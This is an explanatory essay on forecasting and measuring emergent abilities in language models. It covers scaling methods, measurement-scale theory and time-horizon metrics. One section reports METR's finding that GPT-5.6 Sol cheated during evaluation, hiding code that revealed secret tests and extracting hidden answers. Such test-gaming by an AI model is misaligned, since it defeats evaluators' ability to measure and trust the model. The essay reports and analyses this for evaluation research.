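Repeated sampling needs no surrogate, because it measures the success rate directly. Hu and colleagues, who call their version PassUntil, used it to forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from models with 30 million to 1.5 billion. One method fitted a single curve to the average success rate on a test. The other fitted a curve for each question and averaged the results, using the loss to help with questions that the small models almost never got right. The tests were HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and two BIG-bench tasks. HumanEval appears twice because the researchers trained two series of models on different text.

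| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract gives the error as 0.05%, the best of the four results. On Emoji Movie, the task with a reputation for emergence, the question-by-question forecast was off by 19% and the simpler one by 9%. Those are still good forecasts of success rates so low that an ordinary test would probably miss them, and they predict the metric Wei cares about.

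But the predictions don't extend far in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, since the amount of training text grew in proportion, took about 2.6 times as much computation to train. Its success rate never exceeded 6%, so the experiment didn't involve forecasting a rise from failure to reliable success.

Hu and colleagues use the term "accelerated emergence" for cases where performance improves faster than their formula predicts. They didn't try to forecast performance on these tasks and only fitted curves to the results afterwards. They suggest that a network may contain several circuits that can each solve the task, with the best one determining the success rate. A hypothetical example shows how this would affect a forecast. Suppose a set of rough heuristics succeeds with probability e^(−10) in a small model, and each tenfold increase in size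 shrinks that exponent by a fifth. A general method starts at e^(−40), but its exponent shrinks by three quarters each time.

| Size relative to the smallest model | Heuristics | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 54% |

Someone who measured the two smaller models perfectly would see the heuristics at work and predict a 0.6% success rate for the largest, which would actually succeed more than half the time. A two-circuit formula fit the measured curves better than the standard one, but this is weak support because a formula with more adjustable constants usually fits better. Hu and colleagues accept that their check was superficial, but warn that predictions from any curve fitted to the early part of a rise could fail if an unknown circuit takes over.

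### Fine-tuning as a preview

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how to forecast improvement when every available model scores near chance. They knew of no existing method for doing this, although forecasts can be very accurate once some models have started to improve.

Their method uses fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, models begin to improve at a higher pre-training loss than they do when they only see a few examples in the prompt, so weaker models succeed. More fine-tuning examples move the starting point further. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data and fitted

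E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which improvement begins, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using checkpoints of the smallest model to forecast when the two larger ones would start to improve. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which improvement began (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

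| Test | What it asks for | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam answers in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Solutions to mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

This is the best evidence that forecasters can sometimes predict a jump while scores are still flat, but it doesn't depend on a smoother metric. Snell and colleagues scored the models by ordinary accuracy and got the extra information by finetuning the small models. When they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, performance still stayed flat and then improved, as Du and colleagues had found.

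Predicting a jump 4.3 times ahead in computation would not have been enough for the MMLU jumps of 2022, where the first model above chance used at least 14 times as much computation as the model before it. Snell and colleagues compare their result with OpenAI's, which used models with a thousandth of the computation to forecast abilities that were already improving.

The four tests were also not blind, because the larger OpenLLaMA models already existed and the comparison that favoured this formula over the alternatives used the same four tests. On GSM8K, one forecast from an intermediate checkpoint failed, probably because of noise, although an earlier one had succeeded.

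Snell and colleagues made one forecast whose outcome nobody knew. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of the problems at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. Snell and colleagues predicted that improvement would begin once loss fell another 0.15 nats, at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this on. Their standard of success is also loose at that scale. If 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, an error of 0.1 nats could easily change the predicted size by a factor of two.

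The researchers don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change that further pre-training would have brought anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They also doubt it will work as well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills in one task.

### Opposite trends in one flat line

Wu and Lo tried to forecast jumps from the flat stretch itself. Their evidence that easy and hard questions follow opposite trends comes from 56 models and six multiple-choice tasks: MMLU and five from BIG-bench.

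The decline and recovery on hard questions is called U-shaped scaling. One explanation for the decline is that a question can contain an easier, misleading task, which models learn to do first. For example, a hard MMLU question asks where, by the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". On average, the smaller models gave a probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the negation and 0.18 to the correct one, an error that a model with no knowledge of physics would not make.

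If such a decline partly hides an improvement on easy questions, separating the easy questions from the hard ones should reveal trends that a forecaster can extend. Wu and Lo sorted each test's questions into three groups by how well the models below the jump had done on them. They fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extended both, averaged them, and converted the result into accuracy. This method, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich, predicted the rise on MMLU, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

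Wu and Lo's prediction is closer to a reconstruction than a forecast, because they found the threshold by looking at the full plot and then used it to decide which models were below the jump. They chose a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions and a second-degree one for the hard questions because those suited the shapes they had already seen. On MMLU, the easy curve came out too high and the hard curve too low, so their average was more accurate than either. A forecaster who hadn't seen the jump would have had no reason to prefer those polynomials to others that go down instead of up.

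Sorting questions by the small models' results may also exaggerate the contrast. If models only became more confident in guesses they share, questions where the shared guess happened to be right would look easy and improving, and the others would look hard and declining. Sorting with a separate set of models would help rule this out.

The metric was a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability. With this metric, the overall curve for a Persian question-answering task became smooth, but the overall curves for MMLU and arithmetic still turned sharply upwards.

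### How many tasks follow a simple curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study that had reported reliable scaling. After a simple transformation of the loss, performance rose in a straight line on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Jumps are therefore only one of several ways a forecast can fail.

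Small choices in the set-up could change how performance appeared to scale. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure their loss on a common text. When they used ordinary web text, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve faster on a conversational question-answering task than models trained on another, called C4. When they used computer code, the order reversed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one laboratory's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which used a different number of answer options.

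The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose whole curve, seen afterwards, was close to a straight line, not a success rate for forecasts. A forecaster who saw only the small models might still have been wrong about some of those 18 tasks, and a better formula might make some of the other 28 predictable. A trend can also be missing because the range of models was too narrow, as happened with one set of yes-or-no questions. Lourie, Hu and Cho say their result describes current practice and that better techniques may improve on it.

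According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy is easier to forecast when one team trains all the models in the same way, because it then often follows a simple power law. In more realistic settings, noise, differences in training and emergent abilities frequently break this pattern.

In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues separate forecasting an ability from improving a model. They rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their size and design differ. A developer who finds a way to reach a given loss with less compute therefore also needs less compute to reach whatever abilities come with that loss, even without knowing what they are. This is useful for engineering but less reassuring for safety, because a laboratory can make steady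 progress towards abilities that nobody has predicted.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a newer kind of surrogate, rBridge, which uses a leading model's written reasoning to weight a small model's loss so that the loss tracks the target task better. This should make small models cheaper to develop. rBridge seems less suited to predicting an ability that even the leading models lack, since their reasoning on the task would be a poor guide.

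### Seeing it coming

Stanford HAI drew a much larger conclusion from the mirage paper in a 2023 article. It headed one section "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and told readers they needn't worry about stumbling onto AGI by accident. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Schaeffer himself says in the article that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

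The mirage paper contains no forecast that could support predictions of AGI's arrival. It rescored the outputs of existing models and claimed only that some reported abilities were artefacts of the analysis. Predicting AGI would also require a continuous metric for it, a known value at which it would arrive, and a scaling law that holds up to that value. Researchers had at least a continuous metric for four-digit addition. The title of a 2022 forum post, *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, is more careful ("sharp left turn" means a sudden leap in what AI systems can do). That "may" expresses about as much confidence as the later experiments justify, and only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

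In Quanta Magazine, Koyejo made the milder claim that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". That is fair if compared with the 2022 view that nobody could have foreseen these jumps. Tianshi Li objected in the same article that the paper doesn't say which metrics will change abruptly or when. Her objection has held up well, since the co-authors began their own follow-up by admitting that such forecasts had remained elusive. Xia Hu of Rice University worried instead that larger models will inevitably borrow knowledge from other tasks and models. If so, measuring one task in isolation may miss what drives the next improvement. Alex Tamkin hoped the dispute would lead to "a science of prediction".

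A forecast's usefulness for safety depends on when it becomes available. Suppose a laboratory uses ten times as much computation for each new model, and can forecast abilities that appear at up to 4.3 times the computation of the model it tests. If a dangerous ability appears only at the end of the new run, the laboratory can forecast it only from a model with more than twice the computation of the previous generation. Unless the laboratory trains an intermediate model first, it has to use a checkpoint from the new run, when the new model is already about a quarter trained. That would still leave time to stop or to prepare safeguards. Snell and colleagues' method also requires examples of the task to train on, so it can't be used to forecast an ability that nobody has thought of.

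A convincing record would consist of forecasts that researchers published before anyone trained the larger model. They would have to choose the tasks in advance, using only those on which every existing model scores at chance under the usual metric. For each task, they would state the surrogate, the formula that links it to accuracy, and a range for the amount of computation at which accuracy will begin to rise. Because two runs of the same size can differ by luck, the forecasts should be probabilities, and more than one training run would be better where the budget allows.

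The list would also need tasks on which models don't improve. If models begin to improve on 10 of 40 tasks, someone who always predicts "no change" is right 75% of the time. Forecasts from the surrogate would have to beat both that baseline and forecasts from accuracy alone, for models trained with at least ten times as much computation. Outsiders would find this test hard to organise because developers change their training text between generations, so equal loss no longer means equal ability. The laboratories could run it on their own models by depositing sealed forecasts before each large training run and opening them afterwards.

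## What follows when a concept rests on one metric

Researchers can test whether a rise in scores was predictable by publishing forecasts before a training run. But such a test cannot show whether the rise was sharp. Steepness depends on the metric's scale, which researchers choose, a problem psychologists faced long before language models existed.

### Ordinal and interval scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, for example, ranks each mineral above the ones it can scratch. Corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but geologists could give diamond 50 without losing any information. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. Multiplying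 every value by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, keeps equal differences equal, but any other change would make some of them unequal.

Calling a rise in scores sharp means that one difference is much larger than the others. That comparison only makes sense on an interval scale, where equal differences represent equal amounts. Test scores are an interval scale for the number of correct answers, but they may not be one for ability. Going from 20% to 30% takes as many extra correct answers as going from 70% to 80%, but the model's ability may not have grown by the same amount in both cases.

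Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes this objection to most talk about the pace of AI. Calling a model a big leap, or progress exponential, requires a scale on which an extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability.

The measured speedup in a model's progress depends on the scale used. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation used Anthropic's own benchmark index. METR also gave a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. If an invented index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the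 next, progress in the second year is 1.9 times as fast on that index, 1.7 times as fast on its logarithm, and 5.5 times as fast on a score that doubles with every 10 points of the index, though all three put the models in the same order.

### What survives a change of scale

Let y(s) be the score of a model of size s, and suppose researchers replace it with

z(s) = g(y(s))

where g is continuous and strictly increasing. A model that scored higher than another still does. If several sizes had exactly the same score, they still have the same score, so an exact plateau stays flat. A true gap survives too. If scores leap from 10% to 80% and no size in between, however finely spaced, gives a score in between, then z also skips a range of values. In practice nobody has ever tested enough sizes to see a true gap, only wide steps between neighbouring models.

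The slope doesn't survive, because

dz/ds = g′(y) × dy/ds

and g′(y) can be large at one score and small at another. Curvature changes for the same reason. In fact, any continuous curve that always rises becomes a straight line if g is chosen as its inverse, since then z(s) = s. Here are five invented models, each ten times the size of the one before, with the gain over the previous model in brackets.

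| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.02 (+0.019) | −3.91 (+3.00) | −3.89 (+3.01) |
| 3 | 0.30 (+0.28) | −1.20 (+2.71) | −0.85 (+3.04) |
| 4 | 0.90 (+0.60) | −0.11 (+1.10) | 2.20 (+3.04) |
| 5 | 0.999 (+0.099) | −0.001 (+0.10) | 6.91 (+4.71) |

Progress is fastest between models 3 and 4 when measured in probability, between models 1 and 2 in log-probability, and between models 4 and 5 in log-odds. All three metrics are continuous, so following the advice to use a continuous metric doesn't settle where progress was fastest or whether it was sudden.

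Each of these scales has its uses. Probability gives the expected share of correct answers when the model samples. Log-probability is the loss with its sign reversed, so scaling laws apply to it. Log-odds are convenient for combining independent pieces of evidence by addition. But these uses don't show that the units of any of these scales are equal steps in ability.

In the simplest form of the mirage argument, exact match and token edit distance both depend on one quantity, the probability p of getting each token right, so replacing one metric with the other only changes the scale (and reverses its direction). Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth curve therefore doesn't show the true shape of progress any more than Wei's steep one does. To say that the underlying improvement was gradual, they would need a reason to think that equal steps in p, or in edit distance, are equal steps in arithmetic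 skill.

The guarantee about order holds when researchers rescale the final score, but not when they rescale each answer's score and then take the average. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer on each of two questions, and another assigns 0.9 and 0.2. The second model has the higher average probability (0.55 against 0.50), but the first has the higher average log-probability (−0.69 against −0.86), so two continuous metrics can rank the same two models differently.

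### Thresholds throw information away

Multiple choice grade, unlike rescaling, turns many different probabilities into zero, so it can create plateaus and gaps that weren't in the probabilities. Nobody can recover the lost differences from the grades alone.

Averaging over many questions can make the curve smooth again. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, describes an all-or-nothing score as

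A(s) = probability that Z(s) > τ

where Z(s) is a hidden continuous score and τ is the threshold for success. Suppose Z varies between questions with a bell-shaped distribution, and its mean rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in model size. If its standard deviation is 0.2, the share of correct answers goes from 10% to 90% over a 3.3-fold increase in size. If it is 1, the same rise takes about a 370-fold increase. The threshold is the same in both cases, and so is the average rate of progress. Only the spread of the questions differs.

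The claim that the metric caused the jump can mean two things. The metric may have discarded information, in which case a finer metric on the same outputs will show something new. Or it may only have stretched one part of the scale, in which case a finer metric will change the curve's shape but add no information.

### A lesson from memory research

Suppose one group of people recalls 90% of a word list straight away and 75% a day later, while another group recalls 50% and then 25%. The second group lost 25 percentage points and the first lost 15, so the second seems to forget faster. But the odds of recalling a word fell to a third in both groups, so measured in log-odds they forgot equally fast.

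Psychologists call a difference between two differences an interaction. In *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978), Geoffrey Loftus pointed out that a change of scale can remove many interactions. To draw a conclusion about memory itself from such an interaction, a researcher has to assume a particular relation between the strength of a memory and the chance of recalling it. No change of scale can remove an interaction in which the groups swap places between conditions, because rescaling doesn't change which group scores higher in each condition.

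The warning had little effect. In *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions* (2012), Wagenmakers and colleagues drew on citation histories, textbooks, a questionnaire and a year's articles from one journal, and found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of the problem.

A jump in a rising curve is a removable interaction, since it consists of one step between model sizes being larger than another, and rescaling the score can even out the steps. Two other findings in this dispute survive any order-preserving rescaling. In Wei's example, chain-of-thought prompting makes small models worse and large ones better. Wu and Lo found U-shaped curves on hard questions, where scores fall and then rise as models grow. Neither finding shows a sudden change, but both show an effect changing direction as models grow, which a steep curve can't show by itself.

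### Is an ability the same thing as its score?

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it, a view known as operationalism. On this view, if astronomers measure the distance to a star with light and builders measure the length of a wall with a rod, then strictly speaking they have two concepts of length.

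This view would end much of the dispute over emergence, because "emergent under exact match" and "emergent under edit distance" would be two concepts, and GPT-3's addition would be an example of only the first. But if a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, the procedure can't be wrong. Nobody could say that a benchmark measures reasoning badly, or that a model which had memorised the answers lacked the ability. Every change of prompt would also create a new ability. When two thermometers disagree, scientists normally look for a fault rather than conclude that the thermometers measure different things.

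In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed another approach for psychological attributes, such as anxiety, that no single procedure defines. A test of such an attribute has construct validity to the extent that its results fit a network of predictions about how the attribute relates to other things. If people with high anxiety scores behave no differently from others under stress, then either the test or the theory of anxiety needs to change.

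Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made part of this practical in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They proposed measuring several attributes, each by several methods that are as different as possible. Measurements of the same attribute by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measurements of different attributes by the same method. The example below shows how this could work for language models, using invented figures for the model size at which scores first rise above chance.

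| Ability | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 billion | 8 billion |
| Word meanings | 60 billion | 5 billion |

For both abilities, the rise comes at the same model size when the test is multiple choice and much earlier when models write their answers, so it is due to the method. Du and colleagues made this kind of check when they compared MMLU with RACE, another multiple-choice test, and they ruled out the format as the whole cause of the late rise on MMLU. Exact match and edit distance are hardly independent methods when researchers compute both from the same outputs.

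In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, and many gave vague or contested definitions of what they were measuring.

Wei is close to Bridgman when he defends exact match on sums, because he thinks the ability to add consists of getting the right answer. He departs from Bridgman when he treats a jump in the score as a sign of qualitative change in the model, because exact match doesn't measure that change. Schaeffer and colleagues assume something closer to Campbell and Fiske's view, since they expect a real jump to appear under any reasonable metric. They therefore need to explain which metrics are reasonable for which ability. For Krakauer and colleagues, the concept refers to an internal organisation, which researchers must find by other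 means because the score is only a symptom of it.

### Tests for a proposed threshold

All this suggests that before researchers announce that an ability appears at some model size, they should vary everything that isn't part of the claim and check whether the threshold moves.

| What to vary | What would count against the threshold | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The flat stretch disappears under a finer metric with a known chance level | GPT-3's arithmetic under token edit distance |
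| Axis | The steep part moves when the axis changes | GPT-3's three-digit addition on a linear axis |
| Test size | More questions or attempts reveal earlier progress | Rare successes after up to 100,000 attempts |
| Prompt | Another wording or format moves the rise | GPT-3.5's sums with and without commas |
| Random seed | Runs of one size range from failure to success | Transformers adding 40-digit numbers |

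The chance level matters because a metric like the Brier score can improve when a model is only becoming less sure of its guesses. "Prompt" should include the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one version of this software and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral version. A plot that mixed the two could show a jump between models when only the software had changed.

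A claim that fails one of these tests may still hold in a narrower form. If the point at which performance rises depends on the prompt, there may still be a threshold for each prompt, but the claim has to specify the prompt.

Finding the mechanism behind an ability is more useful than plotting another performance curve. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns between checkpoints, which let them identify what changed as well as when. But if the same mechanism also forms in small models after longer training, finding it doesn't support the claim that the ability requires a large model.

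Researchers should also say in advance what would change their minds. Otherwise someone who believes the jump is real can call any metric that removes it arbitrary, and a sceptic can keep trying metrics until one gives a smooth line. For example, researchers might commit to withdrawing the claim that small models lack the ability if the average probability of the correct option rises measurably above chance at least two model sizes before accuracy does, in most of ten runs per size.

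Zhilin Zhao (not the Zhao behind the experiments with 200 seeds) proposes similar checks. He writes that an emergence claim is stronger if it survives checks on the metric, on slices of the test such as easy and hard questions, on the prompt, and on the mechanism. The table should also include slices, since opposite trends on easy and hard questions can cancel out. Hardly any reported case meets his full standard for the mechanism, which requires an internal feature that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes it, another that restores it, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold.

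His list omits random seeds and the size of the test, and it doesn't require researchers to commit to anything in advance. He also advises replacing exact match with a continuous score "when possible", but doesn't say how to choose between continuous scores that give conflicting results.

But his definition of emergence offers a way to avoid the problem of scales. He treats the model sequence, the distribution of questions and the metric as parts of the definition of an ability, and then plots performance against a condition of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. For any finite model the curve is smooth, but as models grow it may approach a step, with success on one side of some critical value and failure on the other. That step would be a true gap, which no continuous, strictly increasing change of metric can close. Researchers could look for it by checking whether the transition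 gets narrower as models grow. They would still be extrapolating from a few finite models to infinitely large ones, and any sharp boundary they found would be between tasks, whereas the 2022 claim was about a sharp boundary between model sizes.

### One model with three time horizons

Other concepts share this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take people two hours, its horizon is two hours. The metric is attractive because its units are familiar, but going from 10 hours to 11 needn't be the same gain in ability as going from 1 hour to 2.

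*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) describes an attempt to measure the horizon of an OpenAI model before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that would reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon estimate depends on how one treats these attempts.

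| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

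This is a worse problem than an uncertain scale, because changing how cheating is scored can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts a horizon of 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 270 hours would presumably put it above both, unless their scores also rose a great deal under the same rule.

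None of the treatments is neutral. Counting an attempt as a success when the model extracted the expected answer measures the wrong skill, because the task was to write the software. Counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it may have been able to do honestly. Discarding such attempts assumes that they resemble the rest, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The choice depends on whether the horizon is meant to measure what a model can do within the rules or what it will get done by any means.

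The estimate also does badly on other tests from the table. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. Because so few long tasks are left, a handful of attempts can shift the result.

METR then did roughly what Campbell and Fiske would advise and turned to other evidence. From the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This approach is sensible, but the evidence is not fully independent, because the benchmark scores came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

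Other measures of the same general idea don't agree well either. In Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, data from inside OpenAI show much shorter horizons on real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and the gap is growing. It is more likely that the two measure different things than that METR's figure is wrong, since benchmark tasks have clear criteria for success and ordinary research often doesn't. An operationalist would accept two separate concepts, but anyone who wants to know how long a task AI can do has to specify which tasks they mean.

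METR has moved in that direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) follow the title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

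### How the word is used in 2026

Writers on AI still tend to introduce emergence with the same two references, the 2022 definition and the 2023 mirage result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* gives each one paragraph. It first says that the abilities "might be" a mirage, but the caption to its reproduced figure says that claimed abilities "evaporate" under a smooth metric. The section cites no later work, so students won't learn from it that Du and colleagues found flat stretches under continuous metrics too. It also says that accuracy and exact match jump because they are "non-smooth, after all", which is true of the score on a single answer but not of the average over a whole test.

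Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, start from the same pair of papers but arrive at a third meaning of emergence. They quote Wei and colleagues' definition, then report that the apparent sharpness is "largely driven" by nonlinear metrics, a considerably broader claim than Schaeffer and colleagues made in their conference paper. They define emergent intelligence in terms of the limit of a model's performance as data, parameters and training steps all grow without bound, and it occurs only if that limit exists. By their analysis, designs like GPT-2 have such a limit and designs like GPT-1 don't.

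This definition doesn't require a jump. A model family that approaches its limit slowly and evenly satisfies it, and Shu and colleagues treat scaling laws, the standard example of smooth and predictable improvement, as a description of how fast models approach that limit. The definition also applies to a design as a whole, so we can't use it to decide whether three-digit addition is emergent and word unscrambling isn't. The mathematics may be useful, but the theorem doesn't support the 2022 claim, and the mirage result isn't an objection to the theorem, because they use "emergence" in different senses.

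### When one metric is enough

A concept can sometimes rest on one all-or-nothing metric without much harm, because the metric measures the outcome somebody has to make a decision about. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168.

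Someone who protects a real network wants to know whether the attacker gets in, so the test's threshold exists regardless of how the results are plotted. A metric that gave GPT-5.6 Sol 80% for getting most of the way would not be more accurate for that purpose, and it doesn't matter whether the rise looks steep on some scale. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

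This defence justifies using the metric only for the decision it matches. Twelve successes on one simulated network don't establish a general ability to hack. Showing that would again require different networks and different methods. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't help much with planning. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, and a series of zero scores gave it no reason to think otherwise, though a record of how far the failed attempts got might have.
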